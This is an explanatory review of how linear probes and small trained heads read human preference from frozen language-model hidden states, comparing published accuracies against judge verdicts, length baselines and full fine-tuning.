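# Linear Probes and Trained Evaluator Heads for Reading Human Preference from Hidden States

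## What is being read from the model, and by what kind of reader?

A neural network that processes text or images computes long lists of numbers on the way to its output. Researchers can train a small, separate classifier on those numbers to predict some fact about the input. The classifiers described here predict human preference, meaning which of two outputs a person liked better. Scoring a model's outputs this way takes little compute because the large network needs no further training. The classifier can also provide evidence about what the network represents internally, although high accuracy alone is not enough to establish this.

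### Hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state. Only the last layer's hidden states feed directly into the output step, which converts them into a probability for each possible next token.

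Mistral-Small-24B, an open language model with about 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers each. A reply of 300 tokens therefore produces 12,000 hidden states, or about 61 million numbers, which is far too many for a small classifier. Whoever builds one has to choose a layer and then a way to reduce that layer's token vectors to a single vector, a step called pooling.

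*OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) uses the hidden state of the last token, which is the only state that can depend on the whole reply in a model that processes text from left to right. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) averages over the reply's tokens at an intermediate layer of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes in both images and text. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) also uses averages, training linear classifiers on at most the last 384 tokens of a conversation. Its model, Ouro, sends every token through the same 48 layers four times, so each reply yields four vectors, one per pass. An average weights every token equally and ignores their order. A more elaborate classifier can learn which tokens to weight more heavily, but it has more parameters to train.

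Another option is to put both replies into a single prompt, ask the model which is better, and take the hidden state just before it gives its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) uses this method with models that judge pairs of replies. A hidden state taken after both replies can reflect a comparison the model has already made, whereas one computed from a single reply cannot.

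In all of these set-ups the model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the classifier trains. A *reader* is any classifier or scorer trained on a frozen model's hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed simple readers as a general tool for studying neural networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. Freezing the model also lets researchers compute the hidden states once, store them, and train as many readers on them as they like.

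### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same request and a label marking the one a person preferred. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical source. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers saw two replies from an assistant and chose the more helpful and honest one or, in conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. Both texts in a pair share the conversation up to the final reply, so they differ only at the end.

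Some pairs involve no human choice. Li and colleagues take captions from the web and change one fact in each, such as the color of a fence from red to blue in a caption about two brown horses beside it. The original counts as the preferred caption. "Preference" here means accuracy about the picture, but a reader trains on these pairs in the same way.

When people supply the labels, they often disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons on average, where chance agreement would be 50%. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement among crowdworkers when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the disagreement apparently came from asking raters to combine helpfulness and safety in a single judgment.

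Some disagreement is error caused by fatigue or carelessness, and some is not error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on earlier research in which disagreement reflects ambiguous meaning or real differences in values. Even careful checking does not remove all disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a large effort to curate preference data, sorts its human-verified labels into objective and subjective ones and concedes that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than simple ones.

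When a reader's prediction differs from the label, either may be wrong, so 100% accuracy is not a sensible target. A reader can, however, match one rater's labels more often than two raters match each other, so the agreement rate is not a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose, for simplicity, that every pair has one answer that most people would give, and that each rater independently gives it with the same probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% corresponds to p ≈ 0.755, so a reader that always picked the majority answer would match about three quarters of one rater's labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore treat the human label as a noisy target and use agreement between annotators only to estimate the noise.

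That calculation assumes raters make independent mistakes, but they also share habits. If most of them prefer longer answers, as the textbook warns they may, the labels will reflect that preference, and a reader that reproduces it will predict the labels more accurately.

### From choices to scores

The usual way of learning from such pairs in deep learning goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without writing a reward function, a formula for how well the agent is doing. Contractors watched pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to give higher rewards to the clips people preferred, while the agent trained to maximize the predicted reward. Researchers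 later applied the method to language models, with people comparing replies instead of clips.

The link between rewards and choices is older still. It is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If s(A) is the score of output A, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A to B at

σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. Training adjusts the scorer to make the observed choices probable, which means minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

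−log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)).

In a toy case, each hidden state has three numbers instead of thousands, and the reader is a single weight vector w. Each number is multiplied by its corresponding weight, and the results are added up.

| | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) | |
| Preferred reply | (2, 1, 0) | 1.6 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.1 |
| Rejected reply | (1, 2, 1) | 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.1 |

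The scores differ by 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the reader assigns a 73% probability to the choice the person made. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. If the person had chosen the other reply, the loss would have been 1.31. A reader that gives both replies the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every pair.

Training then adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss. For a linear reader, the loss falls fastest when w moves along the difference between the two hidden states, here (1, −1, −1). The size of the update is proportional to the probability the reader still assigns to the wrong reply, here 0.27. Adding 0.27 times the difference to w gives (1.07, −0.77, 0.03), which widens the gap between the scores to 1.81 and raises the probability of the right reply to 0.86. Training therefore changes the weights a great deal on pairs the reader ranks wrongly,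 some of which are mislabeled, and hardly at all on pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence.

Christiano and colleagues reduced the effect of a single contrary label by assuming that 10% of all answers are random. They reasoned that people err at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. In the toy case, this assumption changes the probability from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. The probability cannot exceed 0.95, however wide the gap between scores.

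The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to both scores in the table does not change the loss, and the added amount could vary from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. For a linear reader, the difference between the two scores also equals the score of the difference between the two hidden states. Such a reader can express only comparisons that reduce to one number per reply.

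Most studies report pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reader scores the preferred output higher. Chance is 50%. Pairwise accuracy is cruder than the loss because a score gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 10.

### Readers from 41 parameters to billions

The simplest reader is a linear probe, whose score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, as in the toy case. Alain and Bengio used such probes on image classifiers, with one set of weights for each class of object. A single set is enough for preference. An evaluator head is a small trained network, usually nonlinear and sometimes with learned pooling, that turns hidden states into a preference score. The most complex reader is the reward model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it as typically a language model that outputs a single score instead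 of text. Developers usually train the whole model, so its hidden states change along with the score.

| Reader | What it takes in | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of Mukherjee and Sitaram | One verdict read-out from each of 40 layers in a 24-billion-parameter judge | 41 |
| Linear head of Li and colleagues | Averaged hidden state at one layer of a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model | 2,048 |
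| Two-layer head of Rane and colleagues | Last-token hidden state of a 1-billion-parameter model | About 1 million |
| Recurrent evaluator of Kirin | Token states from four passes through a 2.6-billion-parameter model | 4.7 million |
| Full fine-tuning by Mukherjee and Sitaram | The text itself, with every weight of the 24-billion-parameter judge free to change | 23.6 billion |

The probe has only 41 parameters, although each hidden state of that judge has 5,120 coordinates. Mukherjee and Sitaram first apply the judge's own final output step to the hidden state at every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives the verdict the judge would produce if it stopped at that layer. Forty layers give forty numbers, and the probe learns one weight for each plus a constant. Most of the compression therefore happens in the judge's output step, before any training on preference labels. A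 variant works on the hidden states directly. It reduces them to 48 numbers by principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and then fits 49 parameters. The table of directions takes up about a megabyte, but fitting it requires no labels.

Li and colleagues' head is a linear probe with 2,048 weights, one for each coordinate of the hidden state. Rane and colleagues' head adds a middle layer. It maps the 2,048 coordinates to 512 intermediate values, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the rest into a score. The mapping to intermediate values alone takes 2,048 × 512 weights, a little over a million. Setting negative values to zero makes the head nonlinear, so a coordinate can raise the score in some replies and leave it unchanged in others, depending on the remaining coordinates.

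Kirin's evaluator learns which tokens to weight. For each of Ouro's four passes, it subtracts one reply's pooled state from the other's. A recurrent network then processes the four differences in order, carrying a memory from each step to the next. The evaluator outputs one score for the ordered pair rather than a separate score for each reply.

When the model is frozen, fitting a linear probe to the Bradley–Terry loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Adding a penalty on large weights leaves exactly one solution. Training a nonlinear head has no such guarantee, and runs from different random starting points can produce different heads. Parameter count is a rough guide to probe capacity, the range of labelings a reader could fit, because capacity also depends on the reader's form, weight penalties and the amount of training data.

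The number of trained parameters does not show whether the underlying model was frozen. Rane and colleagues also train low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into a model, to change how a 1-billion-parameter model writes its replies. These adapters have about four million parameters, fewer than Kirin's evaluator, yet they alter the hidden states and the evaluator does not. The term "reward model" does not show this either, because both Rane and colleagues and Li and colleagues use it for their heads on frozen models. According to Kirin, a small head on frozen states measures what the states already contain, while end-to-end training measures what training can put into them.

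### Predicting preference and explaining the model

How well a reader can predict preference is an engineering question that accuracy on new pairs can settle, and a larger head, better pooling and more training pairs are all fair ways to improve it. It is harder to establish what a correct prediction shows about the model. A hidden state is computed from the text, and processing cannot add information about the person's choice that the text lacked. A reader therefore tests whether the model has put the information into a form the reader can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same picture as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but the photograph is more useful to someone who needs to escape the lion.

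A probe's accuracy depends on the particular reader as well as on the hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes the property or only that the probe has learned the task. The second explanation becomes harder to rule out as the reader gets larger. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a linear probe that scores near 50% may be reading the wrong layer, using the wrong pooling, or missing information that a larger head would find.

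Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims. Decodability means that a reader can predict the label from the hidden states. Causal influence means that editing the hidden states changes the verdict. Use means that the model relied on that information when it reached its own verdict. Even a sound result with high reader accuracy is evidence only for decodability.

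## How much preference do linear probes and trained heads recover from the same frozen states?

A difference in accuracy between a linear probe and a trained head can be attributed to their form only if both use the same model, layer, pooling, training pairs and test pairs. Few published comparisons meet that standard. The closest for human preference is Kirin's study of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a single-author preprint that covers one model family and one dataset. The accuracies below come from its third version, which corrects testing errors that led to much higher figures in the first.

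### Four readers on one looped model

Kirin calls each of Ouro's four passes a loop. The model rescales its hidden states after each loop, and averaging them over tokens gives 2,048 numbers for each reply at each loop. The probes use 40,000 pairs from the training split of HH-RLHF, with 32,000 for training and 8,000 for testing. Both replies in a pair are always in the same set.

The linear probe is a logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' vectors. It has no constant term, so swapping the replies reverses the sign of its score. Using the last loop, it ranked 61.5% of the held-out pairs correctly, with a 95% interval of 60.5 to 62.6. With all four loops (8,192 numbers), accuracy was 60.6%, although the interval for the one-point drop just includes zero. Kirin also trained a linear probe to label single replies as preferred or rejected. Ranking the same pairs by that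 probe's scores gave 60.8% accuracy, which is statistically indistinguishable from 61.5%.

The nonlinear reader closest to these probes is a small network that scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other. Its input is the last-loop state reduced to 512 principal components. Kirin chose the network's size and weight penalty on a slice of the training pairs and averaged its scores over five training runs. It ranked 64.9% of the held-out pairs correctly. (A similar network that sees both replies at once reached 65.6%, a lead too uncertain to interpret.)

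The recurrent evaluator dates from the first version of the preprint, and Kirin tested the saved copy again without retraining it.

| Reader | Input | Test pairs | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Last loop, 2,048 coordinates | 8,000 held out from the training split | 61.5% (60.5–62.6) |
| Linear probe | 512 principal components of the same states | The same 8,000 | 62.5% |
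| Per-reply network | The same 512 components | The same 8,000 | 64.9% (63.8–65.9) |
| Recurrent evaluator | Token states from all four loops | 8,552 from the test split | 64.7% (63.7–65.7) |

### Where the extra points come from

The per-reply network beats the full linear probe by 3.3 points (interval 2.3 to 4.4). About one of those points comes from the difference in input. A linear probe on the same 512 components as the network reaches 62.5%, and the network beats it by 2.3 points (interval 1.5 to 3.1), or about 184 more correct rankings on 8,000 pairs.

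The linear probe probably does better on the 512 components than on all 2,048 coordinates because it overfits less. Each component is a weighted sum of the original coordinates, so the full probe could reproduce any ranking that the smaller one produces. But with 2,048 weights and noisy labels, the full probe also fits some chance patterns in its training pairs, and a probe with 512 weights can fit fewer of them. A stronger weight penalty might have had a similar effect. Kirin kept the full probe's penalty from an earlier audit but tuned the network's, which gives the network a further small advantage in the 3.3-point comparison.

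Even the 2.3 points may not be entirely due to nonlinearity. Averaging over five runs tends to cancel some of the errors peculiar to each run, but it doesn't help a linear probe, because every run finds the same solution. However, 64.9% may not be the most that a nonlinear network could recover from these states. The network's chosen settings were the smallest width and the strongest penalty that Kirin tried, and a still smaller or more heavily penalized network might have done better.

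The recurrent evaluator scores about three points higher than the full linear probe, but this gap can't be attributed to its architecture because the two setups differ in other ways. The evaluator was trained on 50,000 pairs instead of 32,000, and its inputs can be up to 1,024 tokens long instead of 384. Long conversations are cut off at the end for the evaluator but at the beginning for the probe. The test pairs also differ. The evaluator's near tie with the per-reply network is equally hard to interpret, since learned pooling could have helped the evaluator while some other difference held it back. Isolating the effect of architecture would require retraining the evaluator on the probes' pairs and inputs.

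Small differences between these numbers deserve little weight. The evaluator's accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 65.3% over its five training epochs. When Kirin repeated an earlier test on Ouro-RLTT, a variant of the model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, accuracy changed by about half a percentage point and the predicted preference flipped on 311 of the 8,552 pairs. Kirin suspects that rounding in the low-precision arithmetic caused these changes but has not tested this. Results on Ouro-RLTT are broadly similar, with the linear probe reaching 61.9% and the evaluator 65.0%.

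### Length and norm as rival explanations

A shared preference for longer replies could account for some of this accuracy, so Kirin tested simple rules on the probes' held-out pairs. Picking the longer reply is right 51.8% of the time, and picking the reply whose last-loop state has the larger norm (vector magnitude) is right 52.9% of the time. A logistic regression that combines the difference in length with the differences in norm at all four loops is also right 52.9% of the time. The linear probe is 8.6 points more accurate than that regression (interval 7.2 to 10.1). On the evaluator's own test pairs, the longer reply is preferred 52.9% of the time, about 12 points below the evaluator's accuracy.

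These rules are weak enough to exclude the crudest explanation, but not subtler uses of length. For instance, people may prefer long answers to some questions and short answers to others, and a reader could exploit that even though "pick the longer reply" barely beats chance. Kirin points out that measuring such reliance would require comparing replies of matched length.

### Other models on the same dataset

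The linear result also holds for models that aren't looped. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with only 500 labeled pairs. The probes reached 57% to 62% on HH-RLHF. Galatolo and Beloucif consider this close to a ceiling set by the 63% agreement between raters, but Kirin's per-reply network exceeds 63%.

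In their experiments, averaging over the reply, taking the last token and taking the maximum all worked about equally well, but when the average also covered the prompt, preferred and rejected replies no longer formed distinguishable clusters. Kirin averages over the last 384 tokens of the conversation, which often include text that the two replies share. Subtracting one vector from the other partly cancels this shared text, and the probe still works, but averaging over only the reply might make both the linear and nonlinear readers more accurate.

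A nonlinear head isn't guaranteed to do better than a linear probe. Rane and colleagues trained a head of about one million parameters on 8,000 HH-RLHF pairs, using a Llama-3.2-1B model with weights compressed to four bits each. The head ranked 60–61% of its training pairs correctly, and accuracy on new pairs would usually be lower. Kirin's full linear probe did at least as well on pairs it had not trained on, with about 1/500 as many parameters.

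This is a loose comparison, because the model, pooling and number of pairs all differ. Training was also short, at three passes through the data, or 3,000 updates. Rane and colleagues needed a shared scorer for reinforcement learning experiments and were not trying to find the best head. They report no linear head on the same states, so we cannot tell whether the states, the head or the training limited the fit. The result does show that a large parameter count alone does not produce a close fit, even to the training data.

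### BaseReward: seven heads on a model that probably changed

The largest reported effect of head design comes from reward models for images and text. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares seven heads on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about 200,000 preference pairs for training. The heads differ in number of layers and in activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. The best-performing function, SiLU, multiplies each value x by its sigmoid, σ(x), which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones toward zero.

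| Head | VL-Reward Bench (overall accuracy, %) | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, linear | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Two layers, no activation function | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Two layers, tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| Two layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| Three layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| Four layers, SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| Five layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two-layer SiLU head performs best and the linear head worst. The SiLU head does score highest on both benchmarks, beating the linear head by 5.3 and 5.8 points. But the linear head scores lowest only on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. On VL-Reward Bench, the four-layer head scores two points below the linear head.

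The head in the table's second row has two layers with no activation function between them. These collapse into a single weighted sum, so the head can express exactly what the one-layer head can. Yet it scores 2.9 points higher on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. The difference must therefore come from training or chance. The benchmark appears to be very small. Most of the accuracies reported on it are whole multiples of 1/170, which suggests 170 test pairs. If so, 2.9 points is five pairs, and the SiLU head's lead over the linear head is ten pairs.

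On VL-Reward Bench, most of the SiLU head's advantage comes from questions about hallucination, where accuracy rises from 67.4% to 79.7%. Accuracy rises by about three points on reasoning questions and does not change on general questions. Adding a third layer lowers hallucination accuracy to 67.2%. One more layer seems unlikely to remove a real gain in expressive power so completely. Variation between training runs may explain much of this pattern, and the comparison gives only one figure per head.

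A more basic problem is that these numbers may not come from frozen states. Zhang and colleagues trained their final model on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs at a learning rate of 0.000003, and they don't mention freezing the underlying model. This setup fits training all seven billion parameters. Training a small head on stored hidden states needs far less hardware.

If the underlying model did train, each head had its own hidden states, and the table compares seven complete systems. A linear head is much less restrictive in that setting, because the layers below it can rearrange their states until a weighted sum is enough. The two-layer head may simply have made joint training easier. The comparison is useful to someone building a reward model, but it does not measure how much a linear probe misses.

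### SparseRM: the same head on different inputs

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) froze the model and varied the head's input. They started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these directions. For example, one that mattered for judging truthfulness was labeled as marking wrong or untrue remarks.

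The method has three steps:

1. Run the preferred and rejected replies through the model, pass the last token's hidden state to the autoencoder, and count how often each dictionary direction is active in each group.
2. Keep the 128 directions that favor preferred replies most strongly and the 128 that favor rejected replies most strongly.
3. Take the dot product of the hidden state with each of these 256 directions, and train a head with 512 intermediate units on the results.

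Most of the tests use layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, with about 1,000 training pairs per dataset. Two of the three datasets concern safety. The third consists of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, so its labels record accuracy rather than preference. Liu and colleagues also trained heads on three other inputs, including the full hidden state.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
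|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Autoencoder activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Reducing the hidden state to its values along 256 carefully selected directions lowers the score by at most 0.3 points. Random directions score only 1.4 to 2.9 points below the selected ones, which suggests that the information these labels require is spread widely across the hidden state. This also weakens any claim that the selected directions specifically represent safety or truth.

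Liu and colleagues compared this reader with four reward models they trained with low-rank adapters on the same amount of data. Their head has 0.13 million trainable parameters, while the reward models have between 39 and 108 million. The head was the most accurate on TruthfulQA and beat most of the reward models on the two safety datasets. The comparisons don't include a linear head on the same inputs, so SparseRM shows how far the input can be compressed but not what the nonlinear layer contributes. Telling a true answer from a false one, or a safe reply from an unsafe one, is also probably a much cleaner task than predicting which of two chat replies a crowdworker liked, so accuracies above 90% don't mean that Gemma's states are richer than Ouro's.

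The training loss mattered more than the input. Liu and colleagues used a margin loss, which penalizes the head until the preferred reply outscores the other by a set amount. Replacing it with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Training the head to label each reply separately as good or bad lowered it by 7 to 9 points. In Kirin's experiment, the corresponding change lowered the linear probe's accuracy by less than a point, so the size of the drop evidently depends on the probe or head and on the data. Researchers who changed the head and the loss together could easily mistake one effect for the other.

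Accuracy on held-out pairs also did not show which head was more useful. Liu and colleagues used the heads to filter pairs that a model had generated, then trained that model on the remaining pairs. Filtering with the head built on selected directions gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points better than filtering with the head built on full hidden states, even though it was no more accurate. They attribute this to the selected directions being less affected by the differences between generated text and the heads' training pairs.

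### How large the gap is when only the head changes

Two studies outside preference prediction hold the hidden states fixed and change the head. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts the reward a model can expect to earn on a problem from the model's own hidden states and a few measures of its uncertainty. Predictions from a linear regression with a weight penalty had a correlation of 0.834 with the actual values. Seven nonlinear networks with the same inputs, from one to nine layers deep, scored between 0.754 and 0.814, though the best of them had a slightly lower average error than the linear regression (0.117 compared with 0.124).

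*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies how to choose which of several language models should answer a prompt, given how the user weighs quality against cost. With a frozen encoder, a linear head scored 0.7396 and a two-layer nonlinear head 0.7432. Neither target is human preference, so these figures cannot confirm Kirin's 2.3 points, but they show that a nonlinear head's advantage can be tiny or even negative.

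For human preference, the best available estimate of the gap is 2.3 points, from one model and one dataset. Label noise makes the gap look smaller than it is. Under the simple model of rater error described earlier, each rater gives the majority answer with probability 0.755. If a reader's errors are independent of the raters', each additional point of accuracy on the majority answer adds only 0.51 points of accuracy on individual labels. The linear probe's 62.5% on the labels would then correspond to about 75% on the majority answer, and the nonlinear network's 64.9% to about 79%, a gap of between four and five points. This calculation overstates how much better the network is at recognizing the better reply if part of its advantage comes from learning habits that raters share, such as favoring a certain style.

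## How do frozen readers compare with the model's own verdict and with retraining the model?

The easiest alternative to training a reader on hidden states is to prompt the model to say which of two replies is better, which needs no labels. The alternative that takes the most compute is to retrain the model on labeled pairs. A frozen reader is worth having if it beats the model's own verdict, or if it comes close to retraining with much less compute. Researchers have reported both, but the results depend heavily on the test data and on how well the retraining went.

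### Reading a judgment from contrast pairs

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests linear probes on 15 open language models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. The probes rely on contrast pairs, which are two prompts that differ only in the last token. Both prompts present two texts as Choice 1 and Choice 2 and ask which is better in some respect, but one ends with the answer "1" and the other with "2". The researchers run both prompts through the model, take the last layer's hidden state at each final token, and subtract one state from the other. This cancels whatever the two states share, such as the topic of the texts.

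Part of the remaining difference comes from the token itself, since "1" and "2" produce different states whatever the question. The researchers hope the rest reflects whether the answer fits what the model has learned. To remove the part due to the token, they center the states before taking the difference. They subtract the average of all states ending in "1" from each of those states, and do the same for "2".

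Suppose the differences for four questions in one coordinate are 5, 3, 5 and 3. Their average, 4, comes from the token. Centering subtracts it and leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the sign separates the questions whose better text is Choice 1 from the others. This also removes any constant lean toward one position. Centering works best when the better text comes first about half the time, because otherwise the average also contains part of the preference.

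The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on the centered differences with human labels. The unsupervised probe uses the first principal component of those differences, and finding that component takes no labels. It tracks preference only if preference is the largest source of variation left after centering. Its sign is also arbitrary, so someone still has to work out which end means Choice 1.

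On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, both probes reached an F1 score of roughly 0.8. F1 combines precision and recall, and is usually close to accuracy for a balanced choice between two options. Prompting the same models did worse, even when Maiya and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over both orders of the answers. They repeated the comparison on six other datasets. Three contain summaries or stories that people rated for qualities such as coherence, and three test common sense, for example by asking for the more sensible ending to a story. The unsupervised probe beat prompting for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Within a model family, a small model's probe almost always beat much larger models' verdicts.

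With 5,000 labels, the supervised probe did better still. On three Gemma 2 models, it also beat full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains low-rank adapters, with the same number of labels. The retrained models did relatively poorly on text quality and came closer to the probe on common sense. However, retraining used only one pass through the examples, and Maiya and colleagues expect it to overtake the probe as labels become plentiful.

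### Shared texts in training and testing

The supervised results may be too high. Maiya and colleagues split examples into training and test sets at random, and they don't describe keeping pairs that share a text in the same set. In the summary and story datasets, the researchers built the pairs from texts that people had rated individually, so one text can appear in many pairs. Ten summaries of an article make 45 pairs, with each summary in nine of them. If half of all pairs go into training, a summary in a test pair has a 255 in 256 chance of also appearing in training. A supervised probe can then score higher by memorizing which summaries usually won, an advantage that prompting doesn't have.

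The unsupervised probe is trained without human preference labels, so overlap can't explain its lead over prompting. The retrained Gemma models could also have benefited from the overlap, though perhaps not to the same degree, so the comparison with them is safer.

Training on one dataset and testing on another avoids the problem. With Llama 3.1 70B, a supervised probe trained on the rated summaries in SummEval scored 0.63 on those in NEWSROOM, while the unsupervised probe scored 0.77. Much of what the supervised probe learned from the labels was evidently specific to SummEval, either to its texts or to what its raters cared about.

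### Fifty judges on pairs designed to mislead them

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran a larger test of verdicts against probes, with 50 open models as judges. Their hardest benchmark is the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which the answer that looks better follows the instruction less well. The judges' verdicts matched the human label on 48.3% of these pairs. Accuracy fell to 45.6% when the researchers showed each judge both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Position bias had made some verdicts unrelated to quality, and removing it exposed a more consistent bias toward longer answers. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easier pairs.

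The two probes introduced earlier did far better. The lens probe, which has 41 parameters and combines the verdicts read from every layer, reached 75.8%. The residual-stream probe, which reads 48 principal components of the hidden states, reached 84.6%. Reversing the order-averaged verdicts would give only 54.4% on average, so the probes must have learned more than the judge's tendency to be wrong.

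However, the probes could have learned to rely on answer length. Better answers in this benchmark are usually shorter, and always picking the shorter one is right 79.9% of the time. This rule uses no language model, yet it is more accurate than the lens probe and comes within five percentage points of the residual-stream probe.

To answer this objection, Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before fitting the probes. The residual-stream probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels, and the adjusted lens probe reached 61.0%. Both probes would have scored near 50% if they had detected only surface features. Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested a subset balanced for length, where picking the shorter answer no longer helps. On that subset, a probe scored 68.4% and the order-averaged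 verdict scored 48.2%.

These controls rule out length as the whole explanation, though it could still be a large part. The residual-stream probe's margin over chance fell from 34.6 points to 18.6, so nearly half of it depended on features computable from the text. The remaining 18.6 points are hard to interpret exactly, because the adjustment can't remove unmeasured surface features, such as tone, and may also remove some real information about quality that correlates with length.

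### Results across eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven other benchmarks. The first column of figures in the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers. The other accuracies are averages over the 50 judges.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Order-averaged verdict | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
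| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

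Both probes beat the plain verdict on every benchmark. The order-averaged verdict is a fairer comparison, because it also uses both orders and needs no labels. The residual-stream probe beats it on seven of the eight benchmarks, and its average advantage across all eight is 9.6 points. LLMBar and RewardBench 2 account for about 80% of that gain. On the other six benchmarks, the average advantage is about 2.5 points.

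On HH-RLHF, both probes do worse than the order-averaged verdict. Kirin's linear probe does better than the judges' probes on this dataset, at 61.5%, but the models, inputs and amounts of training data all differ, so the comparison doesn't show why the judges' probes did worse.

Across the eight benchmarks, the weakest quarter of judges scored 50% with their own verdicts and 65% with a probe, and their gap with the top quarter narrowed from 17 points to 8. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a similar pattern in small language models, whose hidden states can support evaluation even when the models write poorly. It proposes that judging a text takes less capacity than producing one. Both studies' results fit that idea, although a trained probe also learns from human labels that the judge's own verdict doesn't use.

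### Predicting when a probe will help

Probes help most on the benchmarks where length best predicts the human label. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore call the length-only classifier's accuracy a surface-confound score and propose using it to decide whether a probe is worth training. Across the eight benchmarks, the score's rank correlation with the lens probe's gain over the plain verdict is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is the same for the gain over the order-averaged verdict, calculated from the figures in the table. Across all 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, the gain is about 5 points larger for each 10-point increase in the surface-confound score.

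The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out, and differences in the judges' average accuracy don't account for it. In a second run with a different random seed, the original scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the new gains. That run used the same eight benchmarks, so it shows that the measurements are stable but not that the rule would hold for a new benchmark. The researchers suggest training a probe when the score is at least 75%, but recommend checking this threshold in any new setting.

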